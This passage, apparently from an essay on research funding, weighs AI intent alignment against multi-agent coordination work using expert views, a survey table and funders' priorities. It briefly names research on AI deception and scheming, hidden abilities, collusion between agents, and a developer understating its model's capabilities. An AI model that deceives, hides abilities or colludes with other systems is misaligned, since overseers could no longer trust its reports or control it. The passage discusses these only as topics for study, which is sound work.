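Shah gave no figures like these. His best guess in 2021 was that, all else equal, intent alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its principal wants) was the better choice on the margin for technical research. Agents of different principals seldom met then. Intent alignment and coordination have both become more urgent and attracted more money since, so his conclusion may no longer hold even if his reasoning was right.

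### Personal fit

Shah also thought that the choice of field usually mattered less than which one a person found more interesting. In the original example, the marginal value was 0.2 for coordination and 0.1 for alignment. A researcher who would get three times as much done in alignment should still choose alignment, since three times 0.1 is more than 0.2. Differences of this size between people seem at least as likely as the invented difference between the fields.

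Newcomers don't yet know what they are good at, so they may also want to consider what a field would teach them. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness but 6 for educational value, because researchers in it see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave.

A donor's choice between fields doesn't depend on personal aptitude, but it does depend on finding good people to fund. The Alignment Project turned down dozens of shortlisted applications, so it could probably have spent more money on alignment right away. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, five of the 31 respondents who favoured research on anticipating dangerous abilities wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. Where funding is the bottleneck, another dollar may do more good than another applicant.

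### Work that cannot wait

If AI makes research much cheaper, a donor might do better to wait. Suppose $1 million pays for one coordination project today and will pay for ten in three years. Waiting is still a mistake if the chance that developers adopt the results falls from 50% to below 5% in the meantime.

A fall like that could happen with anything that has to go into a common standard. Industry bodies are writing the protocols for agents now, and a rule about restraint would be easier to include before millions of shops and assistants depend on a version without one. General theory about bargaining has no such deadline, so it could more easily wait.

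Critch called it "a terrible idea" to let future AI work out how societies should make decisions, because people who hadn't studied the subject would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. This is a good reason to do enough research to check the answers, which could be much less than the research needed to find them.

The same reasoning makes some alignment research even more urgent. People can safely hand research to AI only if the AI does it honestly, and they need to know that it will before they hand it over. Some coordination tools also depend on alignment. One of Critch's readers imagined an AI system that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third, and suspected that sloppy alignment wouldn't be good enough.

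### What experts and funders now prefer

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to asking experts this question directly. Respondents could take existing work into account when they judged how much extra money would achieve, though the scores aren't divided by current effort.

| Research area | Importance (out of 5) | Tractability (out of 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
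| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Multi-agent tests and measurements | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |

The multi-agent areas ranked below tests for hidden failures but above some well-known alignment methods. Those methods ranked lower mostly because of their tractability scores, and a two-year budget of $10 million disadvantages slow, expensive research. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities, more than twice as many as rated any multi-agent area, so its score is a little more trustworthy. O'Brien and colleagues also suggested that companies might neglect this search because a developer may want to meet regulatory standards by understating what its model can do.

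Funders' published plans rarely rank the two fields. Schmidt Sciences, which helps fund the 2026 joint call, has a wider research agenda with three aims. Most of that agenda concerns misalignment, measurement and oversight, and the third aim covers both multi-agent risks and the oversight of superhuman systems. The joint call excludes single-agent safety, partly because other programmes cover it. Google DeepMind lists four priorities for the call: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, secure protocols for identity and commitment, and oversight of agents already in use. In its *Request for Proposals*, the Foresight Institute invites work on multi-agent security, including AI tools that help groups of people reach consensus, and asks applicants to show how their work would improve safety.

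Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still uses the marginal-value rule. Its fellows from MATS, a research training programme, assess possible grants for importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. This suggests that the funder compares particular projects, which makes more sense than choosing between two fields with disputed boundaries.

### Money for neither

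Christiano thought that directly improving institutions in ways that anticipate AI was among the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Another of Critch's readers had worked for a medical equipment company. Regulators in that industry could demand records of every step of development, audit them and keep a product off the market. The reader saw no technical obstacle to regulating powerful AI the same way.

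Some coordination problems need little or no new research. A shop needs none to limit each customer to one heater, and a legislature needs little to require such limits for scarce goods. The 2026 joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners can't fund campaigns for such rules, because it excludes lobbying and research that advocates particular laws. Where a remedy exists but companies won't adopt it, a donor who is free to fund such a campaign might do more good that way than with either kind of research grant.
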